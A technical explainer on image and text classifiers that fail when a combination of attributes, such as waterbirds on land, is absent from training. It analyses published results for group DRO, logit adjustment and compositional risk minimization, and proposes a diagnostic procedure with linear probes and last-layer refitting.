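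The last layer of a standard classifier is linear, so what it learns from waterbirds on water applies to waterbirds on land only if the difference between the network's features for landbirds and waterbirds has roughly the same direction on both backgrounds.

Suppose there are just two features. Landbirds on water are at $(0,0)$, waterbirds on water at $(1,0)$ and landbirds on land at $(0,1)$. A classifier that answers "waterbird" when the first feature exceeds 0.5 gets all three groups right. If the direction is the same on land, waterbirds on land are at $(1,1)$, and the classifier gets them right too. There are two ways this can go wrong:

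- Waterbirds on land are at $(0,2)$. The direction has turned by 90 degrees, and the classifier calls them landbirds. A different straight line would separate all the waterbirds from all the landbirds, but the three seen groups give no reason to choose it.
- Waterbirds on land are at $(-1,1)$. The direction has reversed, and no straight line gets all four groups right.

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, which makes it easier to find a separating line but no easier to choose the right one without the missing group. In an extreme case of Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, the features of very deep networks with random weights represent only whole combinations, so the direction on water contains no information about the direction on land.

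Some pairs of attributes seem especially prone to this. Camposampiero and colleagues found that some pairs were much harder to recombine than others, and that most of their models had trouble with the same ones. In MPI3D, which has pictures of an object on a robot arm, one of the hard pairs was the object's size and the camera's height. The models had little difficulty recombining an object's colour with its scale in Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-drawn scenes. Object size and camera height both change how the object looks in the picture, so a network may have trouble representing them separately. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the results are accuracies, not measurements of feature directions.

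### What happens to ordinary training when a group is dropped

In Mahajan and colleagues' results for ordinary training, accuracy depends heavily on which group is missing. With no group removed, worst-group accuracy is 62.3% on Waterbirds and 52.0% on CelebA.

| Dataset | Group removed | Training images left in its class | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 184 | 67.0% |
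| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 3,498 | 28.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1,057 | 38.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 56 | 38.7% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | about 67,000 | 37.7% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | about 72,000 | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 1,387 | 4.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men | about 23,000 | 27.7% |

Surprisingly, the classifier labels at least 86.7% of non-blond men correctly, even though its training data contained none.

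This happens because removing the non-blond men takes away about 67,000 examples that link being male to not being blond. In the full dataset, only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair. The removal also creates the opposite shortcut, since every remaining man is blond, but only 1,387 of the remaining 96,000 or so images show men. The rest show women, so the network can't use gender to predict their hair colour and has to use the hair. What it learns about women's hair evidently carries over to men. The share of blond people in the training data also rises, from 15% to 25%.

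Removing the blond women has the opposite effect. Only 1% of the remaining training images show a blond person, all of them men. The average and balanced accuracies are consistent with a classifier that recognises about a third of the blond men and almost none of the blond women. The classifier does badly even on blond men, the group it saw in training, so a shortage of blond examples is probably part of the problem.

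Removing the blond men causes no such shortage, because about 23,000 blond women remain to learn from. The network's worst-group accuracy still falls from 52.0% to 27.7%. The 1,387 blond men are less than 1% of the full training set, but without them the network has no evidence that a man can be blond.

MetaShift follows the same pattern. Removing outdoor cats lowers its worst-group accuracy from 63.0% to 49.0%, and removing indoor dogs lowers it to 48.3%. These are the two groups that contradict the shortcut. Removing either group that supports the shortcut raises worst-group accuracy, slightly for outdoor dogs (to 64.3%) and much more for indoor cats.

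On MultiNLI, the collapse to below 1% after removing any of the three groups without a negation word compares with 68.0% on the full dataset. (The paper codes the presence of a negation word as 0 or 1 without saying which is which. But removing any group coded 0 lowers the average accuracy from 81.7% to 63% or less, and only the large groups, those without a negation word, have enough test examples to do that.)

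A shrunken class is a poor explanation for the failure on contradictions, though it could explain some of these failures. Removing the contradictions without a negation word leaves about 11,000 contradictions, yet the worst-group accuracy is 0.0%. Every remaining contradiction contains a negation word, so a classifier can learn that a sentence without one is never a contradiction. The other three scenarios are even clearer evidence of a shortcut, because removing any of the groups with a negation word leaves tens of thousands of examples in its class but lowers the worst-group accuracy to between 14% and 20%.

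### A diagnostic procedure

Finding the cause of a failure requires some labelled examples of the missing group. A tester who created the gap by deleting images can use the deleted images for this. For waterbirds on land, these are 56 training images and 133 validation images, so the test set can stay untouched. The deleted images still must not be used to train or tune the classifier under test.

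The first step is to check the errors in each group. If both groups of a class do badly, the class may have too few examples, which a size-matched control should test before other explanations are considered. If only the missing group does badly, the next step is to rank its images together with the seen images that share its background, as described above. A ranking well above chance means that the classifier has used the bird but the background outweighs it, or that part of the answer was memorised with the seen combinations. A ranking near chance means that, on this background, the score hardly depends on the bird. Either the last layer doesn't use the bird or the features represent it differently on land, and the ranking can't distinguish these two cases.

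The next step is to train a linear probe for each attribute, meaning a linear classifier on the network's frozen features. The bird probe is trained only on images with a water background, where both classes are available, and the classes get equal weight. All these images have the same background, so using it as a shortcut would not improve the probe's fit. The probe is then checked on new water images and tested on land images, including the waterbirds. Its ranking of the images matters as well as its accuracy, because the right cut-off may differ between backgrounds.

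- If the probe works on both backgrounds, the features represent the bird in a similar way on each. The fault is in how the original last layer combines the evidence.
- If it works only on water, the direction for "waterbird" depends on the background, or the features have lost the bird on land.
- If it fails on new water images too, the features represent the bird poorly, or the probe had too few examples (there are only 184 landbirds on water).

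One can train a linear probe to predict the background from the classifier's features on landbirds, then test it on waterbirds. If the probe fails on both, the features contain little linearly readable information about the background, so a background shortcut is unlikely. If it succeeds, the information is available, but the classifier may not use it. To find out, one has to change the background and see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

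The final test is to restore the missing group and refit only the last layer, with the same number of images from each group. The idea comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which argues that ordinary training already learns good enough features for the class. With 56 images per group, the refit has only 224 examples for the 2,048 features of a typical image network, so it needs a strong penalty on large weights. The control is to refit the layer on the three seen groups alone, also in equal numbers. If that works just as well, the problem was the imbalance among the seen groups, not the missing combination.

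The bird probe and the refit together locate the fault:

| Bird probe, trained on water and tested on land | Last layer refitted with all four groups | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The last layer relies on the background or on whole combinations, or gives the missing group no probability |
| Fails | Works | The features contain the bird, but its direction changes with the background |
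| Fails | Fails | No linear layer can use these features for all four groups |
| Works | Fails | The refit itself is probably at fault |

In the first case, changing the last layer or its assumptions about group frequencies may be enough. In the second, examples of the missing group would solve the problem, but without them the network needs features that separate the two attributes. When both the probe and the refit fail, a small nonlinear classifier on the same features is worth trying. If it succeeds, the features contain the information, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use, as in the example with the reversed direction. If it also fails, the network has to learn better features. The last row checks the procedure, because a probe that works on both backgrounds with the same cut-off is itself a last layer that solves the task.

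A classifier may still use the shortcut after a successful refit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The tester should therefore repeat the background swap on the refitted classifier. If many answers still change with the background, the classifier still relies on it, even though the refit reduced the errors.

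## What remedies for rare groups do when a group is missing

Researchers designed the standard remedies for spurious correlations for datasets in which every group has at least a few examples. The remedies still run when a group is missing, but they can then balance or compare only the groups that remain. Mahajan and colleagues tested several of them on the full datasets and again with each group dropped in turn. Worst-group accuracy on two of the datasets was as follows:

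| Method | Waterbirds, no group dropped | Waterbirds, mean over dropped groups | CelebA, no group dropped | CelebA, mean over dropped groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.3% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.3% | 42.3% | 91.0% | 67.8% |
| Logit correction (LC) | 88.7% | 75.5% | 90.0% | 57.4% |
| Supervised logit adjustment (sLA) | 89.7% | 77.3% | 86.7% | 57.4% |
| IRM | 72.3% | 28.7% | 67.7% | 40.1% |
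| VREx | 84.3% | 45.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Mixup | 69.7% | 52.2% | 62.0% | 42.8% |

The dropped groups were missing from the validation data too, so part of each decline may come from worse settings.

### Reweighting and subsampling

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) points out that reweighting cannot help an empty group, because the group has no images to weight. Subsampling has the same limit. It discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 56 images per group on the full Waterbirds training set.

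Subsampling can still balance the remaining groups. Without waterbirds on land, it keeps 184 images from each of the other three groups. A rule that uses only the background is then right on 67% of the training images instead of 96%, so this shortcut is much less useful in training. But every bird on land in the training images is still a landbird. In the example with four Gaussian clouds, the three seen groups were already equally common, and the classifier still got less than half of the missing group right.

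### Group DRO

Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) looks for the parameters with the lowest loss on the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues show that this amounts to preparing for every possible mixture of the training groups. Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

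1. Draw a training image and look up its group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the image and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the network on this image, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

The algorithm never draws an image from a missing group, so that group's weight can only shrink. An optional adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups are easier to overfit. For an empty group this term is infinite, and training cannot reduce it.

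Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the parameters or a short training run. Otherwise the network fits every training image and all group losses approach zero, which leaves almost no difference between groups for the method to balance. On the full CelebA dataset, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with the default penalty. With a penalty 1,000 times stronger, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

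How much remedies for rare groups help depends on which group is missing. In the table below, the "rival" is the group that shares the missing group's background or gender but belongs to the other class. The rival's share is its percentage of the remaining training images.

| Group removed | Rival's share | Ordinary training | Group DRO | sLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 4% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% |
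| Landbirds on water | 23% | 28.0% | 11.7% | 78.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 74% | 38.3% | 67.0% | 79.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 5% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| Non-blond women | 25% | 37.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| Non-blond men | 1% | 86.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% |
| Blond women | 51% | 4.0% | 71.7% | 21.3% |
| Blond men | 41% | 27.7% | 51.7% | 54.7% |

The accuracies are from Mahajan and colleagues, but the following explanation is an inference from them and the group sizes. Group DRO tends to even out the influence of the three remaining groups. If the rival had more than a third of the images, its influence falls, and group DRO beats ordinary training in all three such cases. If the rival had less than a third, its influence grows, and group DRO does worse in four of the five cases. (With waterbirds on water missing, the difference is within the variation between runs.)

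Group DRO scores lowest, 11.7%, when landbirds on water are the missing group. Every remaining bird on water is a waterbird, and giving the three remaining groups equal influence would also raise waterbirds' share of the total weight from 24% to 67%. Both would push the network towards predicting "waterbird", especially on water. The average and balanced accuracies fit this explanation. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raises mean accuracy on waterbirds from about 80% to 93%, but lowers accuracy on landbirds on land from almost 100% to about 85%.

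Removing non-blond women from CelebA leaves its groups in almost the same proportions as those in Waterbirds, yet group DRO doubles worst-group accuracy on CelebA. One obvious difference is the number of images on which the shortcut fails. CelebA still has 1,387 blond men, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, few enough for the network to memorise. The network learns little about the bird from extra weight on images it has memorised.

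The pattern in the rivals' shares doesn't hold for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. When a group with a negation word is missing, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 14–20% to 57–74%, although negation words are rare in the training data. MultiNLI has three classes, so negation words still occur in the other two and don't predict a single wrong class. When a group without a negation word is missing, worst-group accuracy with group DRO stays below 2%.

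### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining starts with ordinary training. One then freezes the network's features $\phi(x)$ and fits a new last layer $w$ to a set with $n$ images from each group:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \frac{1}{n|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(w^\top \phi(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large weights. The method takes little compute and needs group labels only for the images in the balanced set, which can come from the validation data. The Waterbirds validation set has enough images for a balanced set with 133 per group.

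If waterbirds on land are missing, the balanced set contains only three groups and has the same flaw as a subsampled training set, because every bird on land is still a landbird. Mahajan and colleagues did not test this method, so we can only infer how it performs on a dropped group.

Fitting the new layer only to images with a water background, as the diagnostic procedure does with the bird probe, should help. This works only if the features represent the bird in a similar way on land, which is impossible to verify in advance without images from the missing group.

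### Logit adjustment

A logit is the score a network gives to a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. Supervised logit adjustment (sLA) adds a correction to each logit during training:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, a) \propto \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \log \hat{p}(y \mid a)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's logit for class $y$, and $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of that class among training images with background $a$. During training, the correction supplies the information the background gives about the class, so the network has to learn the rest. At test time, the classifier uses the network's logits without the correction.

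Logit correction (LC), from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, adds $\log \hat{p}(y, a)$ instead. The two corrections differ by $\log \hat{p}(a)$, which is the same for every class and therefore cancels. With true background labels, as in Mahajan and colleagues' tests, the two methods have the same loss, which explains why their scores are usually close. (Without such labels, LC guesses the background with a second network that it deliberately trains to rely on the shortcut.)

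The correction requires a margin during training. The full Waterbirds dataset has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, so for a waterbird on land, the network's logit for "waterbird" must exceed its logit for "landbird" by $\ln(3498/56) \approx 4.1$ just to make the two answers equally likely.

If the 56 waterbirds are missing, the correction for "waterbird" on land is $\log 0 = -\infty$. Every landbird on land then gets the right answer with probability one, whatever the network's logits are. Those 3,498 images have zero loss and contribute nothing to training. The network learns to recognise the bird from water images alone, as in the modified last-layer method, but it can also adapt its features. (In practice, a program may replace the zero with a tiny number, which has nearly the same effect.)

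In the Gaussian example, this correction solves the problem. It removes the cloud that has no counterpart in the other class, and the network learns to separate the remaining two by the sign of $x_1$. That rule classifies 84.1% of the missing group correctly, the same share as the best rule for all four groups. If every background occurs with only one class, however, all losses are zero from the start and the network learns nothing.

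The same reasoning fits the Waterbirds results. In the two scenarios where the network must learn from water images (184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds), sLA scores 82.3% and 79.3%. In the two where the network must learn from land images, with only 56 waterbirds, sLA scores 78.7% and 69.0%. The reasoning also fits CivilComments, where dropping one group still leaves seven demographic identities with both toxic and non-toxic comments, and sLA loses less than one point on average.

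The CelebA result is harder to explain. With blond women missing, sLA reaches only 21.3%. All the remaining women are non-blond, so the network has to learn blond hair from 1,387 of roughly 68,000 men and then recognise it on women. Tsirigotis and colleagues justify sLA by assuming that the evidence for a class does not depend on the other attribute. This is nearly true of birds pasted onto backgrounds but less true of hair, which often differs in length and style between men and women. The average and balanced accuracies are consistent with a classifier that recognises about two thirds of the blond men and a fifth of the blond women.

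This can't be the full explanation, because sLA scores 82.3% when non-blond women are missing, even though the network again has to learn from the same men. The validation set may account for the difference. In the successful scenario it contains blond women, so the search rejects settings that fail on them. In the failed scenario, every woman in the validation set is non-blond, so a classifier that calls all women non-blond makes no mistakes on them. One could test this by rerunning the failed scenario with the settings from the successful one.

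Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested grids with many missing cells. Their classifier names the shape of an object on a robot arm, and each shape appears in training in only some of six colours. The test covers all combinations equally:

| Colours per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | Ordinary training | Group DRO | LC, guessed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.3% |
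| 3 | 50% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 61.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 94.6% |

Most of the accuracies are close to the share of combinations seen, as expected if the classifiers got nearly all seen combinations right and nearly all unseen ones wrong. With four or five colours per shape, any two shapes share at least two colours, so the graph is connected and every missing combination is in the discrete affine hull. Group DRO gained nothing even then, perhaps because the network already fitted every seen group, so no group had a large loss to concentrate on.

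Tsirigotis and colleagues' version of logit adjustment, uLA, also infers the attribute but reached 59.6% with two colours per shape and 98.1% with five. It starts from a network pretrained on the training images without labels. In their ablation, the gain came from this pretraining, not the logit adjustment.

### IRM, VREx and Mixup

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (VREx) divide the training data into environments, such as images with the same background. Both look for a classifier that works equally well in all of them. If $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, IRM in its usual form minimises

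$$\sum_e \Big( R_e(f) + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w f)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big),$$

where the second term is large if rescaling the classifier's outputs by a factor $w$ would improve the fit in some environment. VREx minimises $\sum_e R_e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}_e(R_e(f))$, which penalises unequal losses.

Neither penalty can make up for a missing group. If waterbirds on land are missing, the rule that uses only the bird and the rule that also requires water both have zero loss and zero penalty in every environment, provided that they are fully confident. A further reason, from Mahajan and colleagues, is that methods such as VREx assume that the test distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions, which does not follow from the additive energy assumption.

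Mixup trains on averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. Averaging a waterbird on water with a landbird on land gives a faint picture of both birds and both backgrounds, labelled half waterbird and half landbird, rather than a picture of a waterbird on land. Liu and colleagues combine logit correction with a variant called Group MixUp, which blends an image from a rare group with one from a common group of the same class. Group MixUp makes the rare group more varied, but it needs at least one image from that group.

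### What a few dozen examples can change

These methods do much better when the group is rare than when it is missing. On Waterbirds, group DRO scores 87.3% with all 56 waterbirds on land in training and 133 in validation, and 67.0% without them. sLA scores 89.7% with them and 79.3% without them. In Sagawa and colleagues' more thoroughly tuned comparison on the full dataset, group DRO reached 91.4% and reweighting 88.0%.

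Liu and colleagues' results suggest that even fewer examples can help. In their coloured version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, most images of each digit have that digit's usual colour. They varied how many did not:

| Ratio of unusual to usual colours | Ordinary training | Group DRO | LC with Group MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.2% | 63.1% | 71.3% |
| 1% | 52.1% | 68.8% | 82.3% |
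| 2% | 65.9% | 76.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

These are group-balanced accuracies. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 0.5% is at most about 300 unusual images, or roughly three for each of the 90 unusual pairs of digit and colour. Examples of one pair can also help the classifier with other pairs, because a red 3 and a red 7 are both evidence that red does not determine the digit. On corrupted photographs, a harder task with the same ratios, the method reached only 34.6% accuracy with 0.5% unusual examples and 54.6% with 5%. The number of examples needed therefore depends strongly on the task.

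The cost of obtaining a few dozen labelled examples is worth checking before choosing a method for missing groups. Mahajan and colleagues' method, designed for missing groups, has no advantage over group DRO on the full Waterbirds and CelebA datasets (86.0% and 89.0%, against 87.3% and 91.0%). A tester who has deleted a group can restore 5, 10, 20 and then 50 of its images and plot the accuracy each time, with several random draws at each size. Some of the new examples must be held out for validation, and a small validation sample gives only a rough estimate.

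## Training an additive energy classifier

When even a few dozen examples of the missing group are unavailable, the classifier has to infer what the group looks like from the other groups. Mahajan and colleagues designed compositional risk minimization (CRM) for this purpose. CRM trains a network to recognise whole combinations of attribute values, assuming that each value adds its own energy to a total. The same energies can then be used to score combinations that never occurred in training.

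CRM learns $p(z \mid x)$, the probability of each combination given an image, much as an ordinary classifier does. This avoids computing the constant $N(z)$, a sum over every possible image. Modeling the images of each seen group and combining those models to describe the missing group would require $N(z)$ at each training step, and no efficient method computes it exactly for photographs.

### The procedure

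1. Count the training examples in each combination to get its frequency $\hat{p}(z)$.
2. Train a network to predict the combination from one energy per attribute value, the log frequency of the combination and a learned bias.
3. Compute a new bias for every combination, including the missing ones, as an average over the training examples.
4. Choose the frequency $q(z)$ of each combination at test time. The default is to treat all combinations as equally common.
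5. For each test input, compute the probability of every combination and add up those that share a class.

In step 2, the network's last layer has one output per attribute value. Waterbirds needs four (waterbird, landbird, water and land), and NICO++ needs 66 for its 360 combinations. If $\hat{E}(x,z)$ is the sum of the energies for the values in $z$, the probability of a seen combination is

$$\hat{p}(z \mid x) = \frac{\hat{p}(z)\,\exp\big(-\hat{E}(x,z) - \hat{B}(z)\big)}{\sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} \hat{p}(z')\,\exp\big(-\hat{E}(x,z') - \hat{B}(z')\big)}$$

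Training adjusts the network and the biases $\hat{B}(z)$ together to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss, with the combination as the label. Step 3 then computes the *extrapolated bias* from the $n$ training examples:

$$B^{\star}(z) = \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(-\hat{E}(x_i,z)\big)}{\sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} \hat{p}(z')\,\exp\big(-\hat{E}(x_i,z') - \hat{B}(z')\big)}$$

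At test time, the probability of a combination is proportional to $q(z)\exp(-\hat{E}(x,z) - B^{\star}(z))$, and the sum in the denominator now includes the missing combinations. Steps 1 to 3 do not use the frequencies $q(z)$, so a user can change them without retraining.

The additive form matters because a network with a separate output for each combination would never train its output for waterbirds on land. One could compute that score from the other three, but this requires finding the affine-hull weights for each missing combination. Adding energies gives the same result without the weights.

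(The PyTorch listing in the paper departs from the written algorithm in several places. Among other things, it reverses the sign of the energies when it computes the new biases, it still uses the learned biases at test time, and it adds up scores over the backgrounds instead of probabilities. An implementation should follow the written algorithm.)

### Where the bias formula comes from

Under the additive energy assumption, Bayes' rule gives

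$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\,\frac{\exp(-E(x,z))}{N(z)}$$

The classifier's bias takes the place of $\log N(z)$ in this expression. Training can find the bias for a combination that appears in the training data, because a wrong value would make the network predict that combination too often or too rarely. For a missing combination, the bias has to come from the definition, $N(z) = \int \exp(-E(x,z))\,dx$.

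Nobody can compute this integral over all possible images, but the training images are enough to estimate it. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$, the density of the training images, turns the integral into an average over them:

$$N(z) = \int p(x)\,\frac{\exp(-E(x,z))}{p(x)}\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{\exp(-E(x,z))}{p(x)}\right]$$

The density $p(x)$ is itself a mixture of the seen groups:

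$$p(x) = \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} p(z')\,\exp\big(-E(x,z') - \log N(z')\big)$$

Replacing the true energies and constants with the learned ones gives the formula for $B^{\star}$.

The classifier doesn't recover the true energies. It learns only how the combinations compare with each other, so adding the same function $c(x)$ to all their scores would leave its predictions unchanged. This function cancels from the ratio because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. It also cancels for a missing combination in the affine hull, whose score gets exactly one copy of $c(x)$ because the hull weights add up to one. The learned energies may also be off by a constant for each combination, which the new bias corrects.

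For a seen combination, the formula should return the learned bias, because the ratio is $\hat{p}(z \mid x)\exp(\hat{B}(z))/\hat{p}(z)$ and the probabilities a fully trained classifier gives to a group average to the group's frequency. Comparing the computed and learned biases on the seen groups is therefore a quick way to find coding mistakes, although a penalty on the biases or early stopping can cause small differences.

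### What the guarantee requires

Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the exact probability of every test combination under five conditions:

1. Every combination, seen or missing, follows an additive energy distribution.
2. Inputs with a given combination have the same distribution in training and test.
3. Every test combination is in the discrete affine hull of the seen ones.
4. The trained classifier gives the right probability to every seen combination on every possible input.
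5. The chosen test frequencies are the true ones.

A tester can confirm the third condition with the rank check. The fourth can hold only approximately, since it covers inputs unlike any training image. The theorem also assumes the average in the bias formula is exact, and it gives no bound on the error when the conditions nearly hold. It shows that the method gives the right answer when all its assumptions hold exactly, but experiments are needed to measure the error in practice.

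One experiment used artificial data that satisfy the additive assumption by design. The inputs were 100-dimensional points drawn from round Gaussian clouds, with two attributes of 10 to 50 values each. Mahajan and colleagues removed more and more combinations from the training data and tested CRM on all of them. Training on 20% of the combinations was enough for good accuracy. With 50 values per attribute, that is 500 of 2,500 combinations, about five times the theoretical minimum of 99.

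### A worked example

Suppose the training set has no waterbirds on land, and we give the classifier a photograph of a duck in a forest. The training frequencies below are from the Waterbirds dataset with this group removed, and the other numbers are invented. The network outputs an energy of 2 for waterbird, 3 for landbird, 1 for land and 5 for water. Lower energy means a better fit, so waterbird and land fit best.

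The bias for the missing group is computed from the training images. Suppose the ratio in the bias formula is 0.01 for 99% of these images and 19 for the remaining 1%, which look somewhat like waterbirds on land. The average ratio is 0.2, so the bias is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.6$.

| Group | Total energy | Bias | Training frequency | Probability with training frequencies | Probability with equal frequencies |
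|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3 + 1 = 4 | −1.8 | 73.8% | 99.0% | 30.6% |
| Landbird on water | 3 + 5 = 8 | −1.0 | 3.9% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 2 + 5 = 7 | −1.4 | 22.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1.6 | 0% | 0% | 68.1% |

The last column is $\exp(-\text{energy} - \text{bias})$ for each group, divided by the sum over all groups. The values before division are 0.111, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.247. The probability of "waterbird" is 68.1% + 1.0% = 69.1%. With the training frequencies it is 1.0%, because the only group that fits both the bird and the background has a frequency of zero.

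The answer depends on both adjustments, and removing either one changes it to "landbird". If the missing group kept a bias of zero, the starting value in the paper's code, the probability of "waterbird" would be 32%. With the extrapolated bias but the group frequencies of the official test set, where landbirds are 3.5 times as common as waterbirds, it would be 39%.

A weakness of the bias estimate is that it can depend on few images. In the example, about 47 of the 4,739 training images supply 95% of the average. If there were half as many of those images, the bias would be −2.3 and the probability of "waterbird" would be 81%. The less the missing group resembles the seen ones, the fewer images the estimate depends on. A tester can check how stable the estimate is by computing the bias separately on random halves of the training set.

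### Results with one group missing

In the main experiments, a linear layer on top of a pretrained network (ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text) computed the energies. All methods used the same networks and hyperparameter search. The table gives worst-group accuracy, first averaged over all dropped-group scenarios and then in the scenario where each method scored lowest. The best rival is the highest-scoring of the seven other methods.

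| Dataset | CRM, mean | Best rival, mean | CRM, lowest scenario | Best rival, lowest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.7% | 77.3% (sLA) | 73.0% | 69.0% (sLA and LC) |
| CelebA | 81.8% | 67.8% (group DRO) | 73.3% | 51.7% (group DRO) |
| MetaShift | 73.4% | 68.2% (LC) | 70.0% | 62.0% (LC) |
| MultiNLI | 58.7% | 55.0% (sLA) | 31.0% | 20.0% (LC) |
| CivilComments | 67.9% | 65.7% (LC) | 60.0% | 55.0% (sLA) |
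| NICO++ | 40.3% | 37.3% (VREx) | one scenario only | one scenario only |

Averaged over three random seeds, CRM scores highest on all six datasets, but the evidence for a real lead varies. On CelebA and MetaShift, the lead is many times the variation between runs. On CivilComments, the lead is only 2.2 points, but that is about three times its standard error. On MultiNLI, the lead is 3.7 points and the two methods have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.5, so the lead could be due to chance.

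The results don't show that CRM is better on Waterbirds or NICO++. On Waterbirds, it leads sLA by 1.4 points. The paper's tables give three different standard errors for CRM's score (1.0, 1.4 and 1.6), and sLA's is 1.4, so the lead is within the error whichever one is right. The three mislabelled species that Jo and colleagues corrected are another reason to give so small a gap little weight. On NICO++, the standard errors are larger than the lead.

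CRM's advantage is clearer when comparing each method's lowest-scoring scenario, but on Waterbirds those scenarios differ. In CRM's lowest one, where landbirds on water are missing, sLA does better (78.7%).

### Where the lead comes from

About two thirds of CRM's lead over group DRO on CelebA comes from one scenario. With blond men missing, CRM reaches 88.0%, group DRO 51.7% and the best rival, LC, 55.3%. In each of the other three scenarios, the best rival is within about 2 points of CRM:

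| Group removed from CelebA | CRM | Best rival in that scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 81.0% | 82.3% (LC and sLA) |
| Non-blond men | 85.0% | 87.3% (Mixup) |
| Blond women | 73.3% | 71.7% (group DRO) |
| Blond men | 88.0% | 55.3% (LC) |

But the best rival method is different in almost every scenario, and each does badly in some other one. LC, for example, gets 21.0% when blond women are missing. CRM's main advantage on CelebA is that it never fails badly, which matters to a user who can't measure accuracy on the missing group and so can't tell which rival to choose.

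The results on MetaShift follow a similar pattern. CRM leads by 14 points when outdoor cats are missing and by 8 when indoor dogs are missing. These are the two groups that contradict the shortcut. When either of the other groups is missing, CRM does worse than the best rival. Without indoor cats, for example, it gets 73.3%, 7 points less than ordinary training.

On MultiNLI, CRM helps most where ordinary training fails. When the training data has no contradictions without a negation word, CRM scores 63.5% and ordinary training scores 0.0%, although sLA also reaches 58.3%. (CRM's figure appears to be a mean of two runs, since the mean of three whole percentages can't end in .5.) LC or sLA does better than CRM in two scenarios. For example, when the training data has no neutral pairs with a negation word, LC scores 75.3% and CRM scores 62.3%, with a standard error of 8.2 points for CRM.

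### What the gain costs

Higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower accuracy on the other groups. With blond men missing from CelebA's training data, CRM's average accuracy is 91.3% and LC's is 95.0%. CRM correctly labels about 60 more of the 180 blond men in the test set than LC does, but it makes roughly 700 more mistakes overall.

Waterbirds shows a similar trade-off when the training data has no waterbirds on land. Judging from the average and balanced accuracies, CRM correctly classifies about 93% of waterbirds and 85% of landbirds, and sLA about 82% and 96%. CRM has the better worst-group accuracy (83.7%, against 79.3%), but only about 64% of the birds it labels as waterbirds are waterbirds, compared with about 86% for sLA. CRM is therefore the better choice for a user who mainly wants to avoid missing waterbirds, and sLA for one who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

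When no group is missing, CRM loses its advantage on three of the six datasets. It trails the best other method by 2 to 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, and scores 74.7% on MetaShift against group DRO's 80.7%. It is slightly ahead on the other three. The losses may occur because the additive form prevents the last layer from learning how attributes interact, even when the data contain every combination. CRM seems robust on MetaShift, where its score falls by only 1.3 points when groups are dropped, because it starts 6 points below group DRO.

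### Several spurious attributes

CRM's lead is largest on the version of CelebA with five attributes. With one of the 32 groups missing, its mean worst-group accuracy is 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for the runner-up, LC. CRM has a separate energy for each spurious attribute, whereas the other methods use a single attribute that merges them. This is an advantage of the additive form, since adding an attribute with two values takes only two more outputs.

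The size of the lead is doubtful, though, because the scores probably depend on very small test groups. With no group missing, sLA has a worst-group accuracy of 26.3% with a standard error of 26.3 points. For three runs, the mean and standard error can be equal only if two runs scored 0% and the third about 79%. One or two mistakes could cause such a swing in a group with very few test images.

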